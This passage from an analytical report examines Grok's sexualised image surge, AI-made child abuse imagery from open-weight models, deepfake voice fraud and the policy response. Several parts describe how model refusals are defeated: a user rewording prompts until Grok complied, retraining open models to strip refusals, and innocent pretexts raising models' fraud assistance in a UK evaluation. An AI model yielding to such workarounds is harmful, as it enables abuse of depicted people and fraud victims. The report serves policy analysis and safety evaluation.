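| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | Sexualised images of anyone, including people in swimwear | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | About 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |

The estimates conflict less than they first appear to. The CCDH included men and children and covered two more days, while the Times aimed for a conservative figure. Bouchaud found that 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women, which implies that about 43% of all the images showed women dressed that way. That is close to the Times's 41%, though the periods and definitions differ enough that some of the agreement may be chance. In his data, revealing images also appear to have made up a large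 share of Grok's output at or before the start of the surge, so the volume of images may have changed more in January than their content.

None of these percentages measures how many people were depicted against their will. The CCDH did not examine the prompts, so its 3 million includes invented people generated from text alone and any pictures that users requested of themselves. The Times's models also classified pictures rather than requests. Copyleaks, a company that sells AI detection, did try to count non-consensual images. Its conservative estimate, quoted by Indicator, was about one a minute in the stream it observed on 31 December. The CCDH's average is about 190 sexualised images a minute. Copyleaks's estimate comes from the first day of the surge and may cover only a small part of Grok's output, so comparing the two rates does not show how many of the 3 million were non-consensual.

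The totals also exclude everything people made privately in the app or on the website, and they don't show how many people were depicted or how many saw each picture. For scale, Conger and colleagues cite research on Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake images of real people, which hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. The comparison is rough because a video usually takes more work than a still image, and the forum had built up its collection over years.

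### The August count of 821 deepfake attacks

In August 2026, several outlets reported that Grok dominated a count of deepfake attacks in the first half of the year. The count comes from the *2026 Midyear Deepfake Threat Report* by Resemble AI, which sells deepfake detection. Ahmed (2026), the company's chief executive, refers readers of *The Deepfake Watchlist* to that report for the methodology. According to Begeek's *Grok* (2026), the company reviewed 1,760 news articles, identified 821 separate attacks, and linked them to about 3.46 million synthetic files. It attributed 87% of the files to Grok.

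The 87% is a share of files, not attacks, and covers only the files that the company could count and trace to a particular tool. Only 137 of the 821 attacks involved non-consensual sexual images of adults or children. Tom's Guide, however, reported the finding under the headline *Researchers tracked 821 deepfake attacks* and said that Grok "was linked to most of them".

The files attributed to Grok are very probably the CCDH's estimate reused, since 3.0 million is 87% of 3.46 million. Riverfront Times also cites the CCDH's 3 million images to explain the figure. If the estimate was reused, the 87% is not independent evidence about Grok, and it counts every image in the CCDH's total as part of an attack even though the CCDH never established whether the people shown had consented. The count of 821 attacks is still a useful record of what the press covered in those six months, but it provides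 almost no evidence of Grok's share of the attacks.

### Requests, product and publication

X placed the responsibility on users. In a statement TechSpot published, its spokesperson said that X removes illegal content and suspends accounts, and that anyone who prompts Grok to make such content will face "the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". X later said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Neither X nor xAI answered the Times's questions about the images.

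xAI has since pressed the point in court. In July 2026 it sued one of its own users, whom it accused of rewriting prompts until Grok stopped refusing and produced explicit material. Resemble AI's *The Deepfake Watchlist* (2026) reports that xAI's complaint also gave figures for the year so far: more than 52,000 suspended accounts and more than 73,000 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such material.

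Users typed every request, and many must have known that the person in the photograph would object. But the user in xAI's lawsuit allegedly had to work around refusals, whereas in early January "remove her clothes" was often enough. Most of the January requests therefore seem to have used a capability that xAI had left open, which puts more of the responsibility on the company.

The strongest evidence about the product comes from X's change to it. Users were still asking for bikini images after 14 January, but the Grok account mostly stopped producing them. X made this change about two weeks after launch, so it could probably have launched with the same block. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a post from Grok's account that had admitted "lapses in safeguards" by 3 January. The chatbot writes that account's posts, so the admission is weak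 evidence of what xAI's managers thought.

Vergnolle cites internal documents, first reported by the Washington Post, that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year, according to an outside estimate. Vergnolle argues that xAI removed its guardrails, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. The staffing figure is good evidence of neglect but weaker evidence of motive. Much of the rest of her criticism of the safeguards relies on allegations in lawsuits that no court has yet decided.

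Better filters might still have left a serious problem. According to Riverfront Times, an internal xAI analysis found that a model able to make explicit pictures of adults can also make them of children, because it uses the same learned associations for both. The newspaper also reports that xAI's fixes cut the violation rate by only about half. If this reporting is right, part of the risk came from the earlier decision to offer adult content.

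Grok's account posted the picture automatically, whereas an ordinary undressing app leaves posting to the user. The woman in the photograph could come across it, and other users could see it and learn what to type. Imran Ahmed, the CCDH's chief executive, told the Times that earlier nudifying tools had never had Grok's distribution, ease of use or integration into a large platform. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin research group, also found sexual images on X that other AI tools had made without consent. Marsh, its head of tech research, writes in *Sexualized images on X* that the company blocked the group's work on the problem.

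X was also slow to remove sexualised images. On 15 January, a week after the period the CCDH sampled, 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still live. Even after X removed a post, the image could remain available to anyone with its direct web address.

The three causes depended on one another, so assigning each a percentage of the harm would not make sense. If X had returned the pictures privately, it would have prevented most of the public humiliation and much of the imitation, but people would still have had the pictures. Suspending users would have dealt with the worst offenders after they had made the pictures. Only a block in the product could have stopped people from both making and publishing them, and X applied its block to just one of the places where people could use Grok.

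### Action against X as a platform

Britain's case shows how the choice of law determines which cause of harm a regulator can address. On 12 January the communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act, which covers services where users encounter one another's content. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom determined on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation. The investigation could still cover the duties of X's operator, such as assessing the risk of illegal content and removing it quickly. Ofcom then announced an audit in which its researchers would test X and Grok from accounts they controlled.

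Ofcom's investigation into X was still open in late 2026. In *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, Ofcom narrows its scope to illegal content and related complaints. Ofcom had found that some accounts with unverified ages could reach pornography on X, but this was unrelated to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it. Ofcom made no finding on X's duties to children and had not issued a provisional notice, the formal step before a decision. It planned another update before the end of the year. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

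The European Commission is also investigating X as a platform. It announced on 26 January, in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), that it would examine whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, and whether X had sent it a risk report before the launch, as the law requires for features with a critical effect on a platform's risks. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentions Grok, which may be a problem for the company. One rated the spread of CSAM a "low risk item". Based on the corporate and technical links between X and Grok, she concludes that Grok is either part of X or a related system that the reports should have covered, though X could argue that it is a separate service. The Commission had not reached a decision when she wrote on 3 December 2026.

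Some governments acted faster by cutting off access. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines temporarily blocked Grok, according to Riverfront Times. India demanded that X remove obscene material and report on its compliance. French ministers referred X to prosecutors. By March, Le Monde reported, the prosecutors suspected that Musk had encouraged the controversy to raise X's value. In April, Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, faced summonses in France over content on the platform.

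### Action against xAI and its users

In the United States, officials and victims have taken action against xAI, the company that made the pictures. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation. A bipartisan group of 35 attorneys general urged xAI to adopt safeguards immediately, according to the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG). The city of Baltimore has sued xAI over Spicy Mode.

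The most closely watched private case is a class action against xAI that had four plaintiffs by mid-August. The fourth plaintiff is a Wyoming woman whose stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abuse images from her childhood photographs. The plaintiffs rely on Masha's Law, a federal statute that lets victims of child sexual exploitation sue for damages. Resemble AI calls the case one of the first attempts to apply the statute to AI-generated material from a named platform on behalf of many victims. Earlier cases about online CSAM mostly concerned companies that hosted it, so a ruling for the plaintiffs would extend liability to a company whose model generated it.

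Two women in public life have also brought claims. Ashley St. Clair sued in New York over deepfakes that she says Grok made from photographs taken when she was 14. The British MP Jess Asato filed a High Court claim in June over images that she says depicted her being sexually assaulted. xAI has challenged Minnesota's ban on nudification tools in court. A federal judge refused to suspend the ban before it took effect on 1 August, and the case was still pending later that month.

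Individual users have been hard to prosecute, even though Britain has made it a crime to create sexually explicit deepfakes without consent. *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (IBTimes UK, October 2026) reported that anonymous accounts, evidence held by the platform, and suspects or data in other countries were hampering British investigations into Grok-made images.

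## Open-weight image models, nudify apps and child abuse imagery

Requests to Grok pass through xAI's servers, so xAI can keep records, suspend accounts and block a feature. No company can do this when someone runs an open-weight image model on a home computer. Britain's Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) reports in *Harm without limits* (2026) that open models remain the "tool of choice" for offenders who use AI to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

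Many people who misuse open-weight image models do so only through nudify apps, websites or phone apps that turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Teenagers using these apps may depend on the same underlying model as committed offenders.

### From an open model to a school group chat

A developer trains an image model on a vast number of pictures and publishes its parameters, usually for artists, researchers and small companies to use. Other people train the model further on a smaller set of pictures to improve its handling of a particular subject or style, then share the altered version online. The purpose might be to imitate watercolours, but some people do it to produce pornography or CSAM. In December 2025, IWF analysts examined a dark web forum where users could choose from 202 altered models, some of which produced likenesses of child actors, young athletes or identified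 victims of child sexual abuse.

Running an altered model still takes some skill. Nudify app operators remove that obstacle by running the model on a server and giving customers a page for uploading photographs. Every underlying model that the Carnegie Mellon team could identify was open-source.

The operator then needs customers and a way to charge them. *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, the IWF's data for 2025, describes subscription sites where customers can generate pictures from models of different children, some clearly based on known victims. The IWF also found AI-made abuse material in adverts on mainstream social media, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). Businesses like these need advertising networks, payment processors and web hosts, any of which can refuse to deal with them. Such refusals have less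 effect on the dark web, where IWF analysts found that makers mostly give their work away and gain status from it.

Customers then share the pictures. In the Spanish school case of 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward. Eleven boys had reportedly made the images or shared them on Telegram and WhatsApp, and they needed no knowledge of open-weight models to do so.

### Why safeguards on a downloaded model do not last

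Some safeguards that come with an open-weight model are separate programs, such as a filter that checks each finished picture. They work only if the person running the model chooses to run them too.

Trained refusals are part of the model, but further training can undo them. This takes far less data and computing power than building the model did, because the model can usually still draw the forbidden subject and refusal training has only made it less likely to do so. *Beyond the binary*, a report on open-weight models by the European policy group CFG, adds that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they retrain it for something else, and that standard tests often miss the change. The report is about general-purpose models, but image models also store what they learn in parameters that users can retrain.

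Developers cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. A company can fix a flaw in a model on its own servers for every user at once, but downloaded copies keep working, and the people who want to exploit the flaw have the most reason to keep them. Some modifications also circulate as small separate files that are easy to share privately and use offline.

As noted earlier, filtering the training data holds up better against retraining. For image models, Bengio and colleagues describe removing sexual content from training data as an emerging and effective way to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) harder to create. This may not reduce the number of images, because a determined person can teach a filtered model what it lacks or go back to an older, unfiltered one. Filtering should do more to stop people who would have used the model without modifying it.

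### Abuse images in a public training set

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train several image generators, included links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The dataset listed more than five billion web addresses with captions, which developers used to download the pictures. Without needing to view the pictures, Thiel used automated scores to pick out likely candidates, checked many of them against fingerprints of known abuse images, and had child protection organisations verify the results. He identified more than 3,000 suspected entries, and outside checks confirmed about 1,000 of them.

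LAION, the German nonprofit that published the dataset, withdrew it within days. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, using lists from the IWF and other organisations to remove more than 2,000 links. This protected people who built models later, but it could not change models that developers had already trained and released.

The suspected entries made up less than one in a million of the total, so they probably explain little of what image models can do. The IWF explains that a model can produce CSAM without being trained on any, by combining what it has learned about children and about sexual activity. Removing known abuse images from training sets is still worthwhile, because each one records a crime against a child and nobody should be copying it. But to prevent models from combining the two, developers also have to filter out legal sexual content.

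### What the counts of abuse images measure

The IWF's figures are the most widely quoted evidence on AI-made CSAM. IWF analysts review material that the public reports or that they find themselves, and judge each item against British law. The main AI counts cover only items realistic enough for the law to treat them as photographs.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
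| AI-made videos | 13 | 3,443 | – |
| AI-made images | About 7,000 (calculated) | 4,586 | 6,310 |
| Reports containing AI-made material | 193 | 491 | – |

In January 2026, the IWF counted 3,440 AI videos of child sexual abuse for 2025 in *AI becoming 'child sexual abuse machine'* (2026). It later revised the count to 3,443, about 265 times the 2024 total. Analysts placed 65% of the AI videos in Category A, the most severe class in British law, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

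Images and videos together rose far less, by 14% to 8,029 in 2025, according to the IWF's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). That implies about 7,040 items in 2024, nearly all of them images. If the IWF counted both years in the same way, the number of images fell by about a third in 2025 while videos grew to 43% of the total. Part of the rise in videos may therefore be offenders switching from images to video as the technology improved.

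The IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated child abuse images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025, according to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the 2025 total as 4,512, slightly below the 4,586 in the IWF's annual data. On either figure, analysts were finding images at nearly three times the 2025 rate.

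As with incident databases, it is hard to tell how much of the increase comes from new material and how much from better detection. The count can also jump when analysts find one prolific creator. The IWF notes that some creators generate large sets of images of the same child, so there can be far fewer victims than images. Reports containing AI material rose by 154% in 2025, but the average number of items per report fell from about 36 to 16. A few large finds could account for much of the 2024 total.

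There was almost certainly a large real increase in videos. Better searching alone is unlikely to explain the rise, because analysts were already looking for AI material in 2024 and had found thousands of images but only 13 realistic videos. Convincing full-motion video then became much easier to make. The exact multiple means little because the starting number was so small.

The IWF's counts also miss a great deal, because it cannot see material that people keep offline or exchange over encrypted networks. They may miss more as AI images become more realistic. IWF analysts can sometimes identify an image as synthetic only because they recognise the victim and know that the scene never happened. If they don't recognise the child, they may count the image as a photograph. The official share of AI material, 1% of the 449,298 criminal images recorded in 2025, would then be too low.

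The CCDH's estimate for Grok, about 23,000 images of children in 11 days, exceeds all of these totals but uses a broader definition.

### Real victims of synthetic images

Much AI-made CSAM has real victims, though some offenders and commentators have called it victimless, or even a safe substitute for photographs of abuse. The IWF has found altered models trained on pictures of a woman it calls Olivia, whose abuser photographed her between the ages of three and eight. She is now in her twenties, and strangers can download, for free, a model that makes new abuse images of her. Nudify apps also start with a photograph of a real person, and extortionists have used the resulting fakes to threaten girls who had never taken a nude picture.

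The IWF's argument about substitution is reasonable but less certain. The IWF points out that there is no evidence that synthetic material reduces offending, and cites a Finnish organisation's 2021 survey in which 37% of respondents said they had sought contact with children after viewing CSAM. The respondents were dark web users of CSAM who chose to answer, and most of what they had seen by then would not have been AI-made. The survey is a reason for concern about synthetic material, but it does not establish how often viewing leads to contact or whether AI images have the same effect as photographs.

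### Surveys, helplines and schools

Counts of images don't show how many people have been targeted. One of the few international estimates comes from Rebecca Umbach and colleagues, who surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries and published the results in 2024. They found that 2.2% of respondents reported being victims of sexual deepfakes. That figure could be too low because the survey, like incident databases, misses people who never learn that a fake exists. It could be too high because some respondents may have misread the question or answered carelessly, and even a few mistaken answers matter when the true rate is low. The survey also covered only adults and predates much of the recent improvement in image tools.

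Report Remove, a British service that the IWF runs with Childline, lets under-18s report sexual images of themselves and ask for their removal. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports of images that children believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those images may have been made with ordinary editing software, and growing awareness of the service could account for part of the increase. The figures are still useful because they depend on children coming forward, whereas the IWF's main counts, which also rose in 2026, depend partly on where its analysts search.

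The largest known school cases occurred in South Korea in 2024, when users of coordinated Telegram groups made and shared thousands of sexual deepfakes. The IWF reports that the groups involved more than 200 schools and universities as well as the military, that 92% of victims were teenagers or in their twenties, and that more than 80% of the people police arrested were teenagers. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) puts the number of schools above 500. The counts may differ because one includes schools that students named online and the other includes only schools with confirmed cases. Both sources report that most suspects were very young. In response, South Korea criminalized possessing or viewing sexually explicit deepfakes and raised the maximum sentence for making or sharing them to seven years.

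These suspects had little in common with the dark web users who train their own models. Many were targeting people they knew, and they depended on easy-to-use tools and a ready audience. In a British survey that the IWF cites, 12% of 13- to 17-year-olds said they had seen people their age use AI to make sexual pictures or videos of others. But Bengio and colleagues found little agreement among experts on how common AI-made CSAM is in schools, partly because victims are often reluctant to report it.

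### Why matching known images fails on new ones

Online platforms find most known CSAM by comparison. Software reduces each uploaded picture to a perceptual hash, a short numerical fingerprint of its visible pattern, and compares it with the fingerprints of pictures that analysts have already identified. Unlike the hashes that programmers use to check files, a perceptual hash changes only slightly when someone resizes or compresses the picture. If h(x) is the fingerprint of the upload and h(k) the fingerprint of a known image, the software reports a match when

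d(h(x), h(k)) ≤ t

where d measures the difference between the two fingerprints and t is the largest difference the platform accepts. A higher t catches more altered copies but also produces more false matches.

The system has worked well because offenders shared the same pictures over and over. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of several hundred thousand images in repeated circulation. One analyst's decision about a picture could therefore block it on many platforms for years without anyone else having to look at it.

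A newly generated picture has no fingerprint on the list. Even if it shows a known victim, it will not normally match an older picture of them, because the software compares whole pictures and does not identify people. Raising the threshold t enough to catch the new picture would also falsely match huge numbers of innocent ones.

The loss depends on how often people share each image. Suppose an analyst adds a picture to the list immediately after its first upload, and people upload it m times in all. Matching can then catch at most

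1 − 1/m

of the uploads. For a picture that people upload 100 times, the limit is 99%. It falls to 50% for two uploads and to zero if every upload is a fresh picture. Matching therefore still helps with AI-made images that go on circulating, and the IWF adds the realistic ones it finds to its list. It is no help to a girl whose classmates are sending round a picture that one of them made that morning.

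Volume is also a problem for the people who handle reports. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received more than 20 million reports in 2024. Kelley and colleagues recount that it received a million in one day in 2023 because a single meme had gone viral. Staff coped because software could group the copies. A million different pictures would be harder to group, and each could show a child in current danger. If some were AI-generated, investigators might spend time looking for a child who needs no rescue, or mistake a real photograph for a fake.

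Platforms can add classifiers, programs that judge what a picture shows without needing an earlier copy. These can flag new CSAM, but they make more mistakes than matching does, and few outside researchers can help improve them because possessing the necessary training images is a crime. Like other filters, they cannot tell whether an adult consented. StopNCII.org lets adults submit fingerprints of their own intimate images, but they must first know about a fake and have a copy of it. End-to-end encryption prevents a messaging company from reading what its users send, so the company cannot check images on its servers.

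Research on deepfake detection has paid little attention to intimate imagery made by the victim's peers. Raza classified 438 detection papers from 2017 to 2025. Of the 389 that addressed a particular threat, 276 dealt with videos of public figures and only one with peer-made intimate imagery. The search picked up few papers from security and human-computer interaction conferences, where some of the missing work may be, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. A reliable detector would help only partly, since a fake nude can humiliate someone even when everybody knows it is fake.

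### The argument over open release

Supporters of open-weight models have a serious case. Outside researchers can examine a downloaded model for bias or security flaws without asking the developer's permission. Small companies can build on it without paying a large competitor or relying on its goodwill. Hospitals and artists can work on sensitive pictures without sending them to another company. CFG accepts that openness has spread useful technology widely, but it found little direct evidence of open models' economic value. It cites a study which found that open-source software could contribute about 2.2% of national GDP in the long run, but that study measured open-source software in general, not open models specifically.

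Opponents of unrestricted release point out that nobody can reverse it and that much of the harm falls on people who never chose to use the model. The features that create the benefits also create the risks, since a model that keeps a hospital's pictures private does the same for an offender's. IWF analysts have seen dark web users warn one another against using models on company servers because the company might trace them, and some forums ban members who use them. Account monitoring evidently worries these people, but as long as capable open models are available, it mostly pushes them towards tools that nobody monitors.

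Much of the disagreement is about marginal risk. If older open models can already make convincing abuse images, restricting the next one may deprive legitimate users of its benefits without stopping offenders. That argument is strongest for still images. Thousands of realistic videos suddenly appeared in 2025, which suggests that better technology gave offenders new abilities. If developers had withheld every new open model in 2023, offenders might have kept making still images but found realistic video much harder to produce. However, the IWF's evidence on which tools offenders used comes largely from forum discussions, so nobody knows how many of the videos came from open models.

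CFG proposes a tiered approach in which developers release a model openly only when they can show that its risks are manageable. For image models, a sensible condition would be that the developer has filtered sexual content from the training data and tested how easily others can restore the model's ability to generate it. Researchers and small businesses would keep most of the benefits of open release. Some legitimate users would lose out, including artists who draw nudes and companies that make lawful pornography. A developer who ignored the condition could still publish an unfiltered model. The proposal would do more to prevent the next large increase in capability than to deal with models that people already have.

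### Laws on images and their removal

Of the three jurisdictions, Britain has the broadest law on the images themselves. CSAM is illegal there whether or not it was made with a camera, and creating a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent is also a crime.

In the United States, federal prosecutors can use child abuse laws when AI-made material depicts a real child, and obscenity laws when the child is invented. The IWF notes a recent district court ruling that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-made CSAM, but not its production. More broadly, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images without consent, including deepfakes of identifiable people, but the offence does not cover making an image and keeping it.

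The European Union has left much of this law to its member states, some of which have not made AI-generated CSAM illegal. In June 2026, negotiators reached a political agreement on a revised directive that would require all members to criminalise possession of AI-generated CSAM and the supply of AI systems built specifically to produce it. The IWF (2026) welcomed the agreement, which still needed formal adoption, after which each country would have to write it into national law. A separate directive on violence against women requires members to criminalise the sharing of sexual deepfakes by June 2027.

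In the United States, the Take It Down Act has required platforms since May 2026 to remove a non-consensual intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request. Britain's Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, creates a similar 48-hour duty for platforms and search services. According to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026), ministers can also set up a register of intimate images that platforms would have to block, and defying a formal Ofcom order to remove such images is a crime. Two days is quick for a regulator, but a picture can reach every pupil in a school in an afternoon.

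Companies in the European Union relied on a temporary exemption from privacy rules to scan messages voluntarily for CSAM. In *AI-generated child sexual abuse*, the IWF warned that unless negotiators found a solution before 3 April 2026, companies would no longer know whether they could legally look for CSAM, including AI-generated material.

### Laws on the tools

Newer laws apply to the software as well as the pictures. Section 72 of Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* criminalises making, adapting, possessing or supplying a "CSA image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years. The definition covers programs, electronic files and online services, so an altered model counts even before anyone has used it. An internet host that unknowingly stores one is not liable if it acts promptly on finding out. Company directors can be guilty along with the company. As of August, the official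 text still listed the section as not yet in force.

Section 99 covers nudify tools aimed at adults. Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Childrens Wellbeing and Schools Act* lists making, adapting and supplying them as offences but not possessing them, though Osborne Clarke's summary includes possession. In both sections, the crime depends on what the tool was made or adapted to do. So a developer who publishes a general image model with weak safeguards would probably not be guilty, even if others adapt it for abuse.

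A new amendment to the European Union's AI Act prohibits companies from marketing systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) explains that the ban applies to systems built for this purpose and to those that lack reasonable measures to prevent it. It also covers people who deploy a system to make such images. A company could therefore break the law by marketing a general image editor without reasonable safeguards, even if it did not intend the editor to be used this way.

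American law is weaker on tools. As of March 2026, the IWF found no federal law that explicitly banned either nudify apps or models built to produce CSAM. State laws such as Minnesota's fill only part of the gap. An app's operator can also move to a country with no such law and keep serving customers elsewhere, so the IWF and six other child protection organisations called in February for bans everywhere.

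Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the European ban. The European Parliament's *AI Act* describes an exception for systems with "adequate technical safeguards". Regulators have yet to show how they will apply it to open-weight models, which may have adequate safeguards at release that someone removes from a copy soon afterward.

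## Voice clones, deepfake calls and fraud

Most of the material that fraudsters get from AI is ordinary, such as a courteous email, a friendly message on a dating app or a voice reading out payment details, and it does harm only when someone uses it to deceive. This makes it harder for a regulator to judge than the pictures a nudify app makes. Safeguards that examine a model's output therefore find few signs of fraud, and AI's share of the losses is hard to measure.

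### The Arup case, stage by stage

The best-known deepfake fraud took place in January 2024 at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a London-based design firm. Officials disclosed enough to follow most of its stages, though deepfake tools have improved a great deal since then.

The fraudsters needed an employee who could move large sums, and recordings of an executive whom that employee would obey. The Standard's *Hong Kong sees three deepfake video scams since last year* reports that police believe the fraudsters built the fake executive from public video clips and voice recordings. AI can speed up the search for victims by summarising who does what from staff pages and social media profiles. This saves little time on a single target worth millions, since a person with a search engine could do the research in a few days. It helps more when a gang is researching thousands of people who might each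 lose a few hundred dollars.

The South China Morning Post reported that in mid-January, an employee in a firm's finance department received a message about a secret transaction that appeared to come from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. Fraudsters sent messages like this long before chatbots existed, but a chatbot can write them without spelling mistakes, in many languages and with a different version for every recipient.

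Fortune (2024) reports that the employee put aside his initial suspicions and joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and other staff. Hong Kong's security chief later said that the fraudsters had recorded the meeting in advance and did not interact with the employee during it. They gave instructions, made an excuse to end the meeting and continued by instant message. The scam relied on deference to supervisors as well as AI-generated faces and voices. A police inspector quoted in The Standard's *HKs first deepfake video conference scam involving HK200 million* said that fraudsters pose as supervisors because subordinates don't usually interrupt them.

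Newer systems can hold a conversation. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham et al., 2026) cites ViKing, an experimental system that connects a language model and synthetic speech to a telephone line and that extracted sensitive information at substantial rates in controlled tests. But people still do much of the talking in large-scale fraud. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, attributes long-running cryptocurrency investment scams largely to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that use trafficking victims as forced labour. AI may let each worker handle more conversations, but a gang that pays its workers little or nothing has less to gain from replacing them.

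The Arup employee transferred HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) to five local bank accounts in 15 transactions over about a week. He made the transfers himself, and Arup said the fraudsters had not compromised its internal systems. This stage of the fraud did not require AI. By the time police received a report on 29 January, the money had gone, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024).

Public reports of the case do not trace the money beyond those five accounts. Fraudsters generally need accounts in other people's names, and they often recruit people or trick them into helping. The FBI's definitions of romance fraud and employment fraud both include victims who launder money for the criminal. AI might help someone forge an identity document to open an account, but laundering still depends mostly on banks, cryptocurrency and willing or deceived accomplices.

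### How well listeners recognise a cloned voice

*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2024) reports the most widely quoted test of cloned voices. The researchers used ElevenLabs, a commercial service, to clone the voices of 220 people from short recordings. They then played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both, without telling them that some voices might be artificial.

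When listeners heard a real clip and a clone of the same speaker, they judged both to be the same person about 80% of the time. When both clips were real and came from one speaker, they nearly always recognized this. The typical listener mistook two people with similar voices for one person only 11% of the time, so the clones were far more convincing than a soundalike. Another 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%.

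These clips were of strangers' voices and lasted about five seconds on average. A mother knows her son's voice much better, and a phone call gives her longer to listen. But a poor line can hide a clone's flaws, and someone who believes her son is in danger won't be listening for them. Familiarity may also protect people less than they expect. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites a test in which listeners heard the cloned voice of a professor they knew and correctly recognised the clone only 37% of the time.

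Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions, because listeners were better at judging whether a voice was real when clips were longer. Their other test, in which listeners judged whether two voices belonged to the same person, does not support this advice, because longer clips led to more "same person" answers for real and cloned pairs taken together.

Bhatti and colleagues used scripts from typical scam calls, with hesitations and filler words. Their 22 participants correctly classified only 37.5% of clips as human or synthetic, worse than guessing. The clips used only two synthetic voices and two human speakers, so one odd-sounding person could have affected the result considerably. The synthetic voices were stock voices rather than clones.

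*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), a much larger study, suggests that people have become more suspicious without becoming better at spotting fakes. It draws on 35,532 judgements from 1,768 players of an online listening game. Players identified 71.2% of fakes, compared with 72.9% in a 2021 version of the game, but their accuracy on real voices fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. The newer game used different recordings, which may explain part of the drop. If the change is real, customers may also hang up on genuine fraud warnings from their banks.

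Farid co-founded a company that sells deepfake detection, and Müller is affiliated with Resemble AI, which also sells it. Their published accuracy figures are still useful, but none of these tests measured whether anyone would have sent money. The Arup employee paid despite being suspicious, and other people might refuse to pay even if they don't realise the voice is a clone.

### What language models tell a would-be fraudster

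Fraudsters can also use AI for planning and writing. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measured how much useful information language models provide over a series of requests. Police and policy specialists checked the scenarios.

The team used three scenarios: a romance scam, the impersonation of a chief executive, and identity theft. Each had versions for a lone criminal with few technical skills, a lone criminal with more, and an organised group. For each version, the team wrote 12 requests, two for each of six stages: planning, researching targets, faking identities, engaging victims, avoiding detection and expanding the operation. They wrote each set of 12 once with an openly criminal purpose and once with an innocent pretext, making 216 requests in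 all. They also fixed the wording in advance, so the testers did not adapt their requests to a model's answers as a real criminal would.

The researchers tested 14 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral, Meta and xAI, including two "uncensored" open-weight models that had been retrained to remove their refusals. Another model, GPT-4.1, graded 20,088 responses on two six-point scales. One measured how directly a response could be used in a crime: 1 for a refusal, 2 for generic information, 3 for a draft that needed work, 4 for ready-to-use material, and 5 or 6 for tools that could carry out tasks. The other measured how far the information went beyond what an ordinary web search would provide.

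Most responses gave little help. On the scale for usable material, 88.5% scored 1 or 2 and 5.6% scored 4 or more. On the scale for information, 67.5% scored 1 or 2. The uncensored models were more helpful, with 22.5% of their responses scoring at least 4 for usable material. This supports the view that refusal training makes a difference, but the uncensored models also differed from the others in size and developer, which could explain some of the gap.

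An innocent pretext raised the average score by 0.86 points for usable material and 1.20 for information. It made the most difference for identity theft, where models mostly refused openly criminal requests about technical matters. It mattered less for executive impersonation and romance scams. Mai and colleagues attribute this to the unclear line between legitimate and harmful requests in social engineering, the manipulation of people rather than computers. Simple jailbreaks added to the models' standing instructions had almost no effect, but the team did not try advanced ones.

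The scores have several weaknesses. The grading model agreed with human experts on usable material less than the experts agreed with one another. The comparison with web search relied on experts' judgement of what a search would find. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the test covered only text.

The study also measured information, which may not be what fraudsters most need from AI. Someone who has run romance scams for years already knows how they work, but a model that drafts 500 replies a day could save him a great deal of labour. Mai and colleagues cite an earlier test by Heiding and Lermen in which AI-written phishing emails deceived 11% of older volunteers. Such an email needs to be plausible and cheap to produce, but it need not contain hard-to-find knowledge.

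### Why refusals help so little

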